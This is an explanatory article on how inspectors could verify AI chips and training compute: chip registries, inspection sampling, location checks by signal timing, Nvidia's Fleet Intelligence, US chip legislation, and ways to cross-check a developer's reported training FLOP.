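| **Manufacturing fingerprint** | It is the chip that inspectors measured before | Whoever took the first measurement, and the circuit that reads the pattern | Whether the chip was genuine then |
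| **Running test** | Enough working hardware answered in time | Their own computer and their control of the cables | Which chips did the work |
| **Seals and cameras** | Nobody has opened or removed the server since the last check | The makers and installers of the equipment | Whether the last check was right |

### A registry from factory to scrapyard

Keys and fingerprints are useful only if inspectors know which ones to expect. Shavit proposes an international directory of who owns each AI chip. A group of governments would run it on behalf of all inspectors, much as the IAEA serves its member states. US–Russian arms treaties gave missiles unique identifiers for a similar reason.

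The directory would begin at the factory. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants in 2023 that could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, so governments could feasibly monitor the production lines. A larger number of companies then cut the silicon wafers into chips and package them, so the wafers would need secure transport between companies. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. The directory would link each finished chip's identity to its owner, who would have to report any later sale or damage. It would make sense to add the chip's public key and fingerprint at the packaging plant, before anyone has a motive to tamper with it.

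A shared registry would at least let governments start investigations like Malaysia's current one with the same list of chips' serial numbers and last reported owners. Companies can import AI chips into Malaysia without a permit, but since July 2025 they have needed one to re-export high-performance American chips. The trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary re-exported any. Singapore doesn't have full information on where the chips went, and its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said it had not received all the information it requested from the US.

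Owners could also hide working chips by reporting them as scrapped. If the operator of an 8,000-chip cluster writes off 5% of its chips each year, that is 400 chips, enough to fill 50 servers, and some might still work. Inspectors should therefore see the scrapped chips, match them to the registry as far as they can, and watch them being destroyed. Some will be too badly damaged to identify. Shavit expects that owners will rarely have large numbers of unidentifiable chips, and suggests investigating each case.

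Existing chips are a bigger problem. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands without the security features that Shavit's scheme needs, and governments may be unable to find many of them. Inspectors could add these chips to a new registry as they reach them, but they would have no factory record of the chips' keys or fingerprints, and an owner could hide some. Comparing the registry with the total number of chips made and sold would give some idea of how many are missing.

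### How many chips to examine

Inspectors can send a key challenge to every chip, but they can't take every chip apart. They can, however, calculate how many they need to examine. If a fraction q of the units are fake and inspectors check n units at random, the probability of finding at least one fake is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

If 1% of units are fake, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. To find a fake with probability P when a fraction q of units are fake, inspectors need n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − q) checks. For a 95% chance, that is 29 checks if 10% of units are fake, 299 if 1% are, and 2,995 if 0.1% are, or roughly 3 divided by q.

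The size of the fleet barely affects these numbers, as long as it is much larger than the sample. Three hundred checks work about as well for a million chips as for 8,000. But a limit on AI development will probably refer to a number of chips, and then fleet size matters a great deal. Suppose inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing that 8,000 chips are fake or missing:

| Chips on the list | Share that 8,000 represents | Random checks needed |
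|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8% | 36 |
| 1 million | 0.8% | 373 |
| 10 million | 0.08% | 3,744 |

The formula assumes that a check always detects a fake. If a check detects a fake only with probability d, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − qd)^n. If 1% of items are fake and d is 0.5, 300 checks will find at least one fake about 78% of the time. If inspectors only read labels and the labels are good copies, d is zero and no number of checks will help. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, most of what the inspectors could have picked was fake, so their sample size was hardly the problem.

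The choice of sampling unit also matters, because a typical AI server holds eight chips and a smuggler who uses replicas will replace the whole server. An inspector who opens 38 servers and examines all their chips has examined 304 chips but made only 38 independent checks. If 1% of the servers are replicas, the chance of finding one is about 32%. Examining one chip in each of 300 servers is much more likely to find one.

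Some genuine chips will fail the test. If 1% are broken on a given day, about three in a sample of 300 will not respond, and an operator could claim that a replica is just a broken chip. Inspectors could seal any chip that fails and send it to a laboratory, which can tell a broken H100 from an imitation.

### Shavit's sampling scheme

Shavit uses the same arithmetic for the harder task of finding chips that took part in a forbidden training run. Each chip's firmware would occasionally record a hash of the model weights in the chip's memory. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. An inspector would then confirm that a sampled chip's serial number is the one requested, read the stored hashes, and look for signs of tampering. The inspector could visit the site, or the owner could remove sensitive parts such as storage and send the server to a neutral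 place.

The number of chips to sample in each monitoring period is

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ/T).

Here p is the desired probability of detection, H the limit on training compute, a the number of FLOP that one chip can do in a day, and C the number of chips the developer owns. The run lasts T days, each monitoring period lasts Tₘ days, and each chip records an average of f hashes a day. The term H/(aTC) is the share of the developer's chips that the run needs, so it replaces q. The term in e replaces d and is the chance that a chip in the run recorded at least one hash during the period.

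A year-long run at a limit of about 10^25 FLOP would need 314 chips working at the H100's full speed, or 0.31% of the total for a developer with 100,000 chips. With one hash every ten days and monthly monitoring, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of carrying evidence. The formula gives 771 checks a year, or about 63 a month, for a 90% chance of detection. Real training doesn't use a chip's full speed, so the run would need more chips and be easier to find.

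The guarantee applies only to runs that go on to twice the limit, because hashes from before a run reaches the limit can't prove a violation. To catch runs at 10^25 FLOP, an inspector has to set the limit, H, at half that. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer improves a developer's odds of escaping detection by less than 5%, because inspectors sample each chip more times over the longer run.

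Several companies might instead each lend a few chips to a shared run, especially if their government told them to. Shavit proposes sampling all the companies' chips as if they had one owner. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates that finding a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Under the same assumptions, the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted would require about 470 inspectors. If inspectors only had to detect runs ten times larger, they would need about 47.

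### Why the inspector must draw the sample

All these probabilities assume that every chip is equally likely to be selected. If the operator chooses which chips are checked, it will present genuine ones, and a thousand checks will prove no more than one. An operator that learns the selection in advance can prepare those chips. Letting the operator choose the auditor creates much the same problem, so the "friendly" auditor in the Supermicro indictment matters as much as the stickers. Megaspeed's census has this problem too, even if the law firm is honest, because Megaspeed hired it.

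The operator should hand over its full list of chips and locations before anyone draws the sample. If the list is too sensitive to disclose, the operator can hand over a hash of it and later reveal only the sampled entries. This is called a commitment, because any later change to the list would no longer match the hash.

The operator may worry in turn that inspectors will pick the servers they most want to see and call the choice random. To prevent this, each side can choose a secret number and give the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers, and a public formula combines them to select the chips. Neither side can steer the result if it fixed its own number before seeing the other's.

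Inspectors should also count every chip they can't reach as a failed check until they have seen it. Some chips will always be out of reach because a room is locked, a server is under repair or a customer objects. If an operator can exclude even 2% of its chips for such reasons, it can hide all the fakes in the 1% example among them.

### Why all the sites must stop at one moment

Suppose a developer declares three clusters of 8,000 chips each but owns only 16,000 chips. Inspectors visit the first two sites on Monday and the third on Friday. In between, the developer moves 1,000 servers, holding 8,000 chips, from the first site to the third. The inspectors count 24,000 chips, 8,000 too many, even though every chip is genuine and passes every test in the table.

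Inspectors might notice that they had counted the same chips at two sites if they keep records of the chips' keys. Two random samples of 300 from the same 8,000 chips would have about 11 in common. But the developer could say that it moved those chips for ordinary business reasons and has since refilled the first site. The inspectors would have to go back to the first site to check, and the developer could move the servers again.

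A freeze means inspectors don't have to chase chips as they move between sites. At a fixed hour, all shipments stop and the operator commits to a list of which chip is where, including spares, chips under repair and chips in transit. Inspectors then release a new random number and challenge every key at once, so no chip can stand in for another at a different time. After that, they draw the sample and travel to the selected sites. Until they arrive, cameras and seals on the loading doors have to show that no chips have entered or left. Chips in transit stay in a separate column until somebody has checked them on arrival.

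The clusters can keep working during a freeze, because only the movement of hardware has to stop. Taking a sampled server out of a training run interrupts the run, but developers already save checkpoints and keep spare servers because hardware fails regularly. The operator should get as little warning as possible, because with a few days' notice it could bring in servers from an unlisted site and send them back after the inspectors leave.

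## How can an inspector tell where a chip is and whether it has moved?

A chip that signs an inspector's random number could be anywhere with a network connection, because the signature contains no location. The inspector can narrow down the location by timing the response. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds quickly must be nearby.

### Timing the answer

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a study by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, explains how to use response times against chip smuggling. The method times the key challenge that inspectors use to identify chips. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the chip's signature takes to arrive. The inspector then converts that time into a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

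Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond (ms), two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

D = 200 × t/2 = 100t.

If a signal takes 12 ms to travel from the landmark to the chip and back, the chip is within 1,200 km of the landmark. Only the landmark needs an accurate clock, so the inspector doesn't have to trust the chip's clock.

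An owner can make a chip answer late but not early, because the chip can't sign a number it hasn't yet received. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) objects that owners can send location pings through proxy networks. Proxies might fool a system that looks up internet addresses, but they would make a timed answer slower, since the messages still have to reach the chip and come back.

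A fast answer thus proves that a chip is near, but a slow one does little to narrow down its location. In an IAPS example based on real network measurements, a signal from a Tokyo data centre took 4.665 ms to reach a landmark in Osaka. The chip therefore had to be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. That circle includes part of North Korea, but a chip there would be very unlikely to answer so fast, according to the study. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 ms, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, although the real distance is about 1,370 km. This larger circle covers both Japan and much of China, so an inspector would have to investigate further.

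Several landmarks can narrow the area. If two of them lie 2,000 km apart on an east–west line, and the chip replies to one in 12 ms and the other in 10 ms, it must be within 1,200 km of the first and 1,000 km of the second. Circles with those radii overlap in a strip about 200 km wide and 900 km long. If a third landmark, 1,000 km north of the middle of the strip, also gets a reply in 10 ms, the inspector can rule out roughly the southern half of the strip.

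Real networks make the location estimate less precise because every extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 km to the limit. With 4 ms of extra delay on both of the first two readings, the strip would be 1,000 km wide. Internet traffic often takes detours. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. Congestion can add much more delay. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai was about 356 ms, which gives a limit of 35,600 km, more than the distance between any two places on Earth.

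### Limits and estimates

Inspectors can correct for ordinary delays by having the landmarks time one another. IAPS cites one method with a median error below 10 km where landmarks were plentiful. But this gives only a likely position, not a physical limit, and the chip's owner controls part of the connection. In one experiment the study cites, artificial delays moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. In another, controlling a third of the landmarks moved it by about 700 km.

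For export controls, Brass and Aarne suggest a simpler rule. The inspector sets a maximum response time for each landmark and treats any chip that exceeds it as possibly being in a forbidden country. An owner who delays a chip's response can only make it fail the check.

Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would use that figure instead of 200. The Tokyo reading would then give a limit of 1,400 km, which is far enough to include Shanghai. IAPS found that a check using the higher speed might fail to clear more than half of the chips that are where they should be.

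More landmarks would help, since a chip can answer a nearby one faster. Brass and Aarne expected a few dozen to be enough worldwide, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, which comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. A demonstration with Nvidia's H100 used ordinary Google cloud servers, so inspectors might be able to rent some landmarks instead of building them.

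Satellite positioning would be far more precise than timed checks, but GPS signals rarely get through the walls of a data centre, and researchers have faked them with equipment costing about $200. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), drawing on an article in IEEE Spectrum, compares timed checks to Apple's Find My service. This overstates their precision, because Find My can help someone locate a set of keys, while timed checks are meant only to establish which country a chip is in.

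### Detecting a move

Repeated checks establish each chip's normal round-trip time. If a chip's time rises from 8 ms to 14 ms, somebody may have moved the chip, or the data centre may have changed its network connection. A new connection should affect every chip at the site, so if the times rise for 800 chips but not for the other 7,200, the inspector should ask about the 800.

Short moves are much harder to detect. Moving a chip 50 km changes the ideal round trip by at most half a millisecond, which ordinary network variation can easily hide. In the earlier example, a developer moved 1,000 servers from one declared cluster to another between visits. Timing would probably reveal this if the clusters were on different continents, but not if they were on opposite sides of the same city. Moves across national borders can also be hard to detect, because the distances can be short. Singapore is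 only about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur, and Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad.

A landmark inside each data centre would give tighter limits on where a chip could be. But at such short range, the time the chip takes to sign its answer makes up a large part of the measured delay, and the operator can more easily tamper with a landmark in its own building.

### When a chip doesn't answer

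Only a chip that is switched on and connected can respond to a timing check, so Avellar and Grunewald point out that these checks reveal little during shipping and storage. Smugglers typically divert chips in transit, according to Transformer. To cover this stage, the US government has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, usually in the packaging but in one 2024 case inside the servers. I-Connect007 reports that people involved in diverting chips said they search for the trackers.

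A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, boxed up, on an isolated network or in another country. The operator can offer any of the innocent explanations, and the dummy servers in the Supermicro case would have been as unresponsive as real servers still in their boxes. Inspectors could learn more from a missing response if they set deadlines, for instance by requiring each chip to respond within 30 days of delivery and weekly after that. If 2% of a cluster's 8,000 chips are normally out of service, about 160 won't respond on any given day, but the list should change as the operator repairs them. If the same 160 still don't respond after three months, inspectors should ask to see them.

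Even a quick reply shows only where the chip's key is, so an owner who has extracted the key can have another device reply from the declared site while the chip works elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by hardware fingerprints instead. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests. Inspectors would need much larger tests before relying on this method for millions of chips. They would also need to confirm that the fingerprint and the timed reply come from the same device, because an owner could otherwise use a different device for each.

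### Timing compared with visits, seals and cameras

Physical inspection works on chips that are switched off and can establish exactly which rack a chip is in, but it is expensive. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found timed checks more cost-effective and concluded that the best system would probably add a small number of inspections to the timed checks, according to CSET's *export controls* page.

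Seals can help between visits, but a seal on a server's case moves with the server, so it can't show that the server has stayed in place. To show that, inspectors have to seal the rack to the building or seal the door of the room.

| Method | How closely it places a chip | Works on switched-off chips | What it shows between visits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timed answers** | Usually a region or country | No | Longer moves, if the chip still answers | Extracted keys and slow networks |
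| **Site visit** | The exact rack | Yes | Nothing | Cost |
| **Video walkthrough** | The rack on screen | Yes | Nothing | Staged or synthetic video |
| **Seals on racks or doors** | The sealed rack or room | Yes | Whether anyone has broken in, once inspectors return | Copied seals |
| **Cameras at the doors** | The building | Yes | What goes in and out | Gaps in the recording |

Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking timing first, then sending inspectors or asking for a video walkthrough if something looks wrong. This is a sensible use of a small staff as long as inspectors also make some random visits, because an owner who had extracted the keys would otherwise never give them a reason to come.

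### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US would have to install it. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted, although Epoch's total includes other makers' chips.

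The operator installs an open-source program on its servers that reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs (TecnoAndroid, 2026). The data includes power use, temperature, hardware status, system configuration and network delay, and the chip signs all of it, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026). However, TecnoAndroid lists attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not for Hopper, which includes the H100. If that is right, inspectors checking H100s would depend on data that the operator's own computer could alter.

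A signed delay reading also isn't enough. If the operator's server measures the delay and the chip then signs the result, the signature shows only that nobody changed the number afterwards. The distance limit holds only if a trusted landmark measures the delay. Before the tool's release, an Nvidia official said it would estimate location from communication delays with Nvidia's own servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. But Nvidia has not said how it will establish location during US government audits, when the new requirement takes effect, or how it will enforce the requirement or penalise customers that ignore it.

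Nvidia also plans to inspect equipment at customers' sites after delivery. These inspections and the software could help the US government find smuggled chips. A rival government would have to trust Nvidia's location servers, in addition to the key certificates it would already have to trust. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as back doors, which Nvidia denies.

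### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of location check. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still had to pass the whole package before the act could become law.

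The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion. The bill as introduced gave the department 180 days after enactment to impose the location requirement, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Eastland reports that the final negotiations changed the bill only slightly, but does not say whether they kept the deadline.

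According to *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaign page in favour of the bill, the bill's text also forbids interpreting it as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that could hinder how a chip works. Inspectors would get information about chips but no power to turn them off. Since the Act covers exports, it would not help verify the location of chips that stay in the United States.

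Industry groups had opposed the tracking rules as burdensome and asked for a review of whether they were technically feasible. Nvidia's use of Fleet Intelligence weakens the concern about feasibility, though nobody has published results showing how well the tool works when a chip's owner is dishonest.

### The Senate hearing

In 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who sell the finished machines to data centres or cloud companies. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any chips. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled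 by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that his prepared testimony presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent diversion.

Huang also told senators that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, but was still investigating. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after the company blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed's earlier claim that Nvidia's reviews had found no illicit transfers is less reassuring as a result, since reviews can't rule out smuggling in shipments that nobody was allowed to inspect. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of falsely claiming to have counted every Megaspeed chip, and said some were reportedly turning up in Shanghai, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia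 CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Investigators have not published a chip count that would settle the dispute.

### Why location doesn't identify the user

A company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing any, and every chip would pass a location check. Hoefer gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand in this way. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify.

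A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts chip exports based on who uses the chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country on a US control list (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

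Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. It can do twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The limit of 12 million TPP therefore equals about 750 H100s. At 40% of capacity, these would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for stricter duties.

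Linked data centres count as one if they operate as a single pool. The limit also applies when a customer from elsewhere is training a model for a restricted company. Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt if the operator reports it.

To apply the rule, an exporter has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knows of the restricted use. Companies that want to trade therefore bear the burden of missing records, which helps a regulator with few inspectors. But the licence requirement applies to exports and transfers of chips. As Holland & Knight describes it, a data centre that already has enough chips seems to face less pressure to answer.

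An inspector checking the limit would need to add up the computing that all restricted customers receive. Several customers with different names could belong to the same parent company, and in a data centre with 8,000 H100s, 750 chips are less than a tenth of the total. Some operators only house servers that other companies own, and may not know who is using them. According to a legal advisory on Mondaq (2026), such operators may still be liable under US export law and should find out who owns the chips, who has access and for what purpose.

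Before selling or renting out chips, companies can check corporate filings for a customer's hidden owners. Avellar and Grunewald consider this effective for screening buyers but unsuitable for continuous monitoring. A customer might pass the check and later change owners or let someone else use its account. The inspector would therefore also need current rental contracts, payment records and logs of who used the chips.

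## How can a reported training-compute figure be checked?

An inspector who knows that a site holds 8,000 genuine H100s can work out how much training could have happened there, but not how much compute went into a particular model. The developer calculates that figure, and inspectors can redo the calculation using facts about the model or the hardware.

### Two formulas

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its weights are also known as parameters. If a model has P parameters and trains on D tokens, its training compute is about

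C = 6 × P × D.

In the forward pass, the model processes a token by multiplying each parameter by a number and adding the result to a sum, which is two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about four more operations per parameter. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × P operations per token, where P is the number of parameters.

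The formula fits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so P should be the number used per token. If a model uses a tenth of its parameters per token, counting all of them would overstate its training compute tenfold.

The hardware formula is the one behind the earlier example of 10,000 chips:

C = N × L × H × U.

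Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the training achieved. Erben and colleagues put utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. The "GPU utilisation" on many monitoring screens is a different measure, the share of time that a chip is doing something, so a chip can have 100% GPU utilisation while doing 40% of the arithmetic it is capable of.

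A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits each number uses. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an inspector who assumes the wrong format will get an estimate that is off by a factor of two. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) counts all operations equally, whatever the format, and lets providers choose either formula. Erben and colleagues would require providers to report both.

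### Llama 3.1 as a test case

Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024, for outsiders to compare the two. Its technical paper gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, so

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B lists 30.84 million H100-hours of training. At their full 16-bit speed, the chips could have done about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Dividing the reported training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by that maximum gives a utilisation of about 35%. Meta's paper reports a utilisation of 38% to 43%.

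Part of the gap arises because the first formula leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Most of Llama's training used passages of about 8,000 tokens, but about 5% used passages of 131,000. When Erben and colleagues included this computation, the total rose to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 37%.

Lost time could explain the rest. Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 H100s, and something failed about every three hours. Meta reports that the cluster was training effectively more than 90% of the time. If the chips ran at 41% utilisation for 90% of the hours and did nothing useful in the remainder, the average would be 37%. Failures alone probably didn't cause a drop that large. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures lowered utilisation by only about 1%. The hours on the model card may also include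 later training stages, although Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) took only about 1% as much computing as the main run.

All of these figures come from Meta, so although an inspector would have no reason to doubt them, their agreement shows only that Meta's accounts are consistent. An inspector could learn more from outside records. Spread over 16,384 chips, 30.84 million chip-hours is about 78 days, which the inspector could compare with the site's power bills or, if the developer had rented the chips, with the cloud company's invoices.

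### How large an error would show

If a developer in Meta's position had reported its hours honestly but only half its tokens, the implied utilisation would be about 17%, low enough to prompt questions. If it had left out a third of the tokens, the implied utilisation would be 23%, which is within the normal range. An inspector who knew only the hours could narrow total compute to between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples, which for Llama would give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 45% more than the parameter formula gives.

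Such differences are common among honest reports. For 23 models with published details, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and they cite earlier work in which the difference reached a factor of two. They would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold is safe for an accusation, but inspectors should start asking questions at a factor of two.

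Erben and colleagues would also average the two estimates to get a single official number. They recommend the geometric mean in their main text and the harmonic mean in an annex. Either reduces honest error, but a falsely low estimate would lower the official number. If one estimate is 2 × 10^25 and the other 5 × 10^24, the geometric mean is exactly 10^25, which is not above the EU's threshold for stricter duties. It would be better to keep both numbers and make the developer explain the difference.

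An inspector with access to the weights can count the parameters directly, but the number of training tokens is harder to check because developers often train on the same data more than once. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. An inspector who measured only the stored data would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

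Erben and colleagues would accept cluster-wide averages for the hardware formula, because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure about every half hour and logs from each chip would be unwieldy. Averages are reasonable for a routine report, but nobody can audit them. To allow an audit, the developer could keep the full logs, give inspectors a hash of them at the end of each day, and later hand over whichever logs the inspectors choose.

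The Commission requires an estimate to be accurate to within 30% of the reported number, in the provider's best judgement, and expects the provider to document its method and assumptions. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25. Inspectors would have to look closely at any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^24. The 30% margin is narrower than the average gap between the two formulas' results, so doing both calculations isn't enough to show that an estimate falls within it.

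### What belongs in the total

Two people with perfect records can still reach different totals if they count different stages. The Commission uses two definitions. For a model without systemic risk, training compute is the compute that directly contributed to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the provider must count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. An inspector comparing two figures for the same model should first check which definition each one follows.

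Erben and colleagues start from a narrower rule. They count compute that updates the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model. Their study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

| Computing | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Abandoned runs and experiments** | Excluded if they helped only by teaching the developer's staff something | Excluded |
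| **Making synthetic data** | Included unless the data is public | Excluded if other models could reuse the data |
| **Training a teacher model for distillation** | Excluded | Excluded, but the teacher's work during the new model's training counts |
| **Training a reward model, which scores answers** | Excluded | Excluded unless the two models train each other |
| **Reinforcement learning** | Included under the general rule | Included, with the model's own attempts |
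| **Merged models** | Included for all the models merged | Shared training once, plus each model's separate training |
| **Fine-tuning before release** | Included | Included |

Neither has a special rule for restarts. If a crash erases a day of training and the developer repeats it, the lost day probably doesn't count, because it didn't contribute to the final weights. The hardware formula still includes it unless someone subtracts those hours.

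Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. According to the European Commission, a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100. Generating the data can take more compute than training on it. Generating a trillion tokens with a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, while training a model of the same size on the best tenth takes 2.4 × 10^23. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used for generation because the data could also be used to train other models, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

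In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The attempts themselves don't change any weights, so a developer could easily record them as inference. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to train on it, so counting only the training would leave out more than 99% of the total. Language models spend a smaller share of their compute this way, but that share has grown. By one estimate, DeepSeek used about 20% of its R1 model's compute after the main training run, mostly to improve reasoning.

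The two sets of rules differ most over models assembled from existing ones. If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model, the total under the Commission's rule is 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, or 10^25 FLOP. They admit that developers could hide compute this way but saw no evidence that anyone had. The Commission's rule is safer because it closes this loophole before anyone exploits it.

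Erben and colleagues also propose that, unless the regulator asks, providers needn't keep detailed track of operations that together use less than 20% of the total compute. This saves paperwork when a model is far above or below a threshold, but near a threshold it would let a developer report about 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 10^25.

Inspectors can avoid most arguments over names by working backwards from the finished weights. For each set of weights, they ask which weights it started from, what training changed them, and which non-public data went in. They continue until every branch ends in random starting values or another company's model, and they count each stage once. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a base model, then fine-tuned two copies, using 10^24 on each, and merged them. It then used 1.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 10^24 to generate private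 synthetic data. The total, 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, exceeds the EU's threshold, although no single stage does.

A developer could still lower its reported figure by relabelling work as an evaluation or an experiment, since the Commission's total excludes both. Inspectors could ask for a list, in chip-hours, of everything the developer ran while making the model, then apply the exclusions themselves and require the developer to justify each one.

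### Energy and performance

Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating compute from energy use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 30.84 million chip-hours would use at most 21.6 gigawatt-hours, plus the energy for servers and cooling. A developer that declared 10 gigawatt-hours for that many chip-hours would have to explain how its chips ran at less than half power. The energy figure is independent evidence only if it comes from the electricity supplier or a meter that inspectors trust.

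Regulators could also estimate compute from a model's test performance, since models trained with more compute generally perform better. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating further if a model does far better than its reported compute would suggest. Such a result helps regulators choose whom to inspect, but it is weak evidence of a false report because the developer may have better data or algorithms. A distilled model is also likely to do better than its reported compute would suggest, and the Commission tells its developer not to count the compute used to train the teacher model.

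### Re-running parts of the training

To go beyond the developer's arithmetic, inspectors can ask to see the training happen again. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, but they can repeat small parts. Jia and colleagues (2021) proposed such a scheme in *Proof-of-Learning*. Adapted for a regulator, it would work as follows:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, along with the code, settings and exact data used between checkpoints.
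2. It gives the inspector a hash of each item as training proceeds, so it can't rewrite the record later.
3. After the run, the inspector selects some intervals.
4. A computer that both sides trust loads the checkpoint at the start of each interval, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
5. If they match, the inspector calculates the compute for one step and multiplies it by the number of steps.

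Shavit's 2023 plan for inspecting chips connects this record to hardware. When inspectors find hashes of model weights on a sampled chip, the developer has to produce a training record that contains those weights. If the developer can't, the chip was used for undeclared work.

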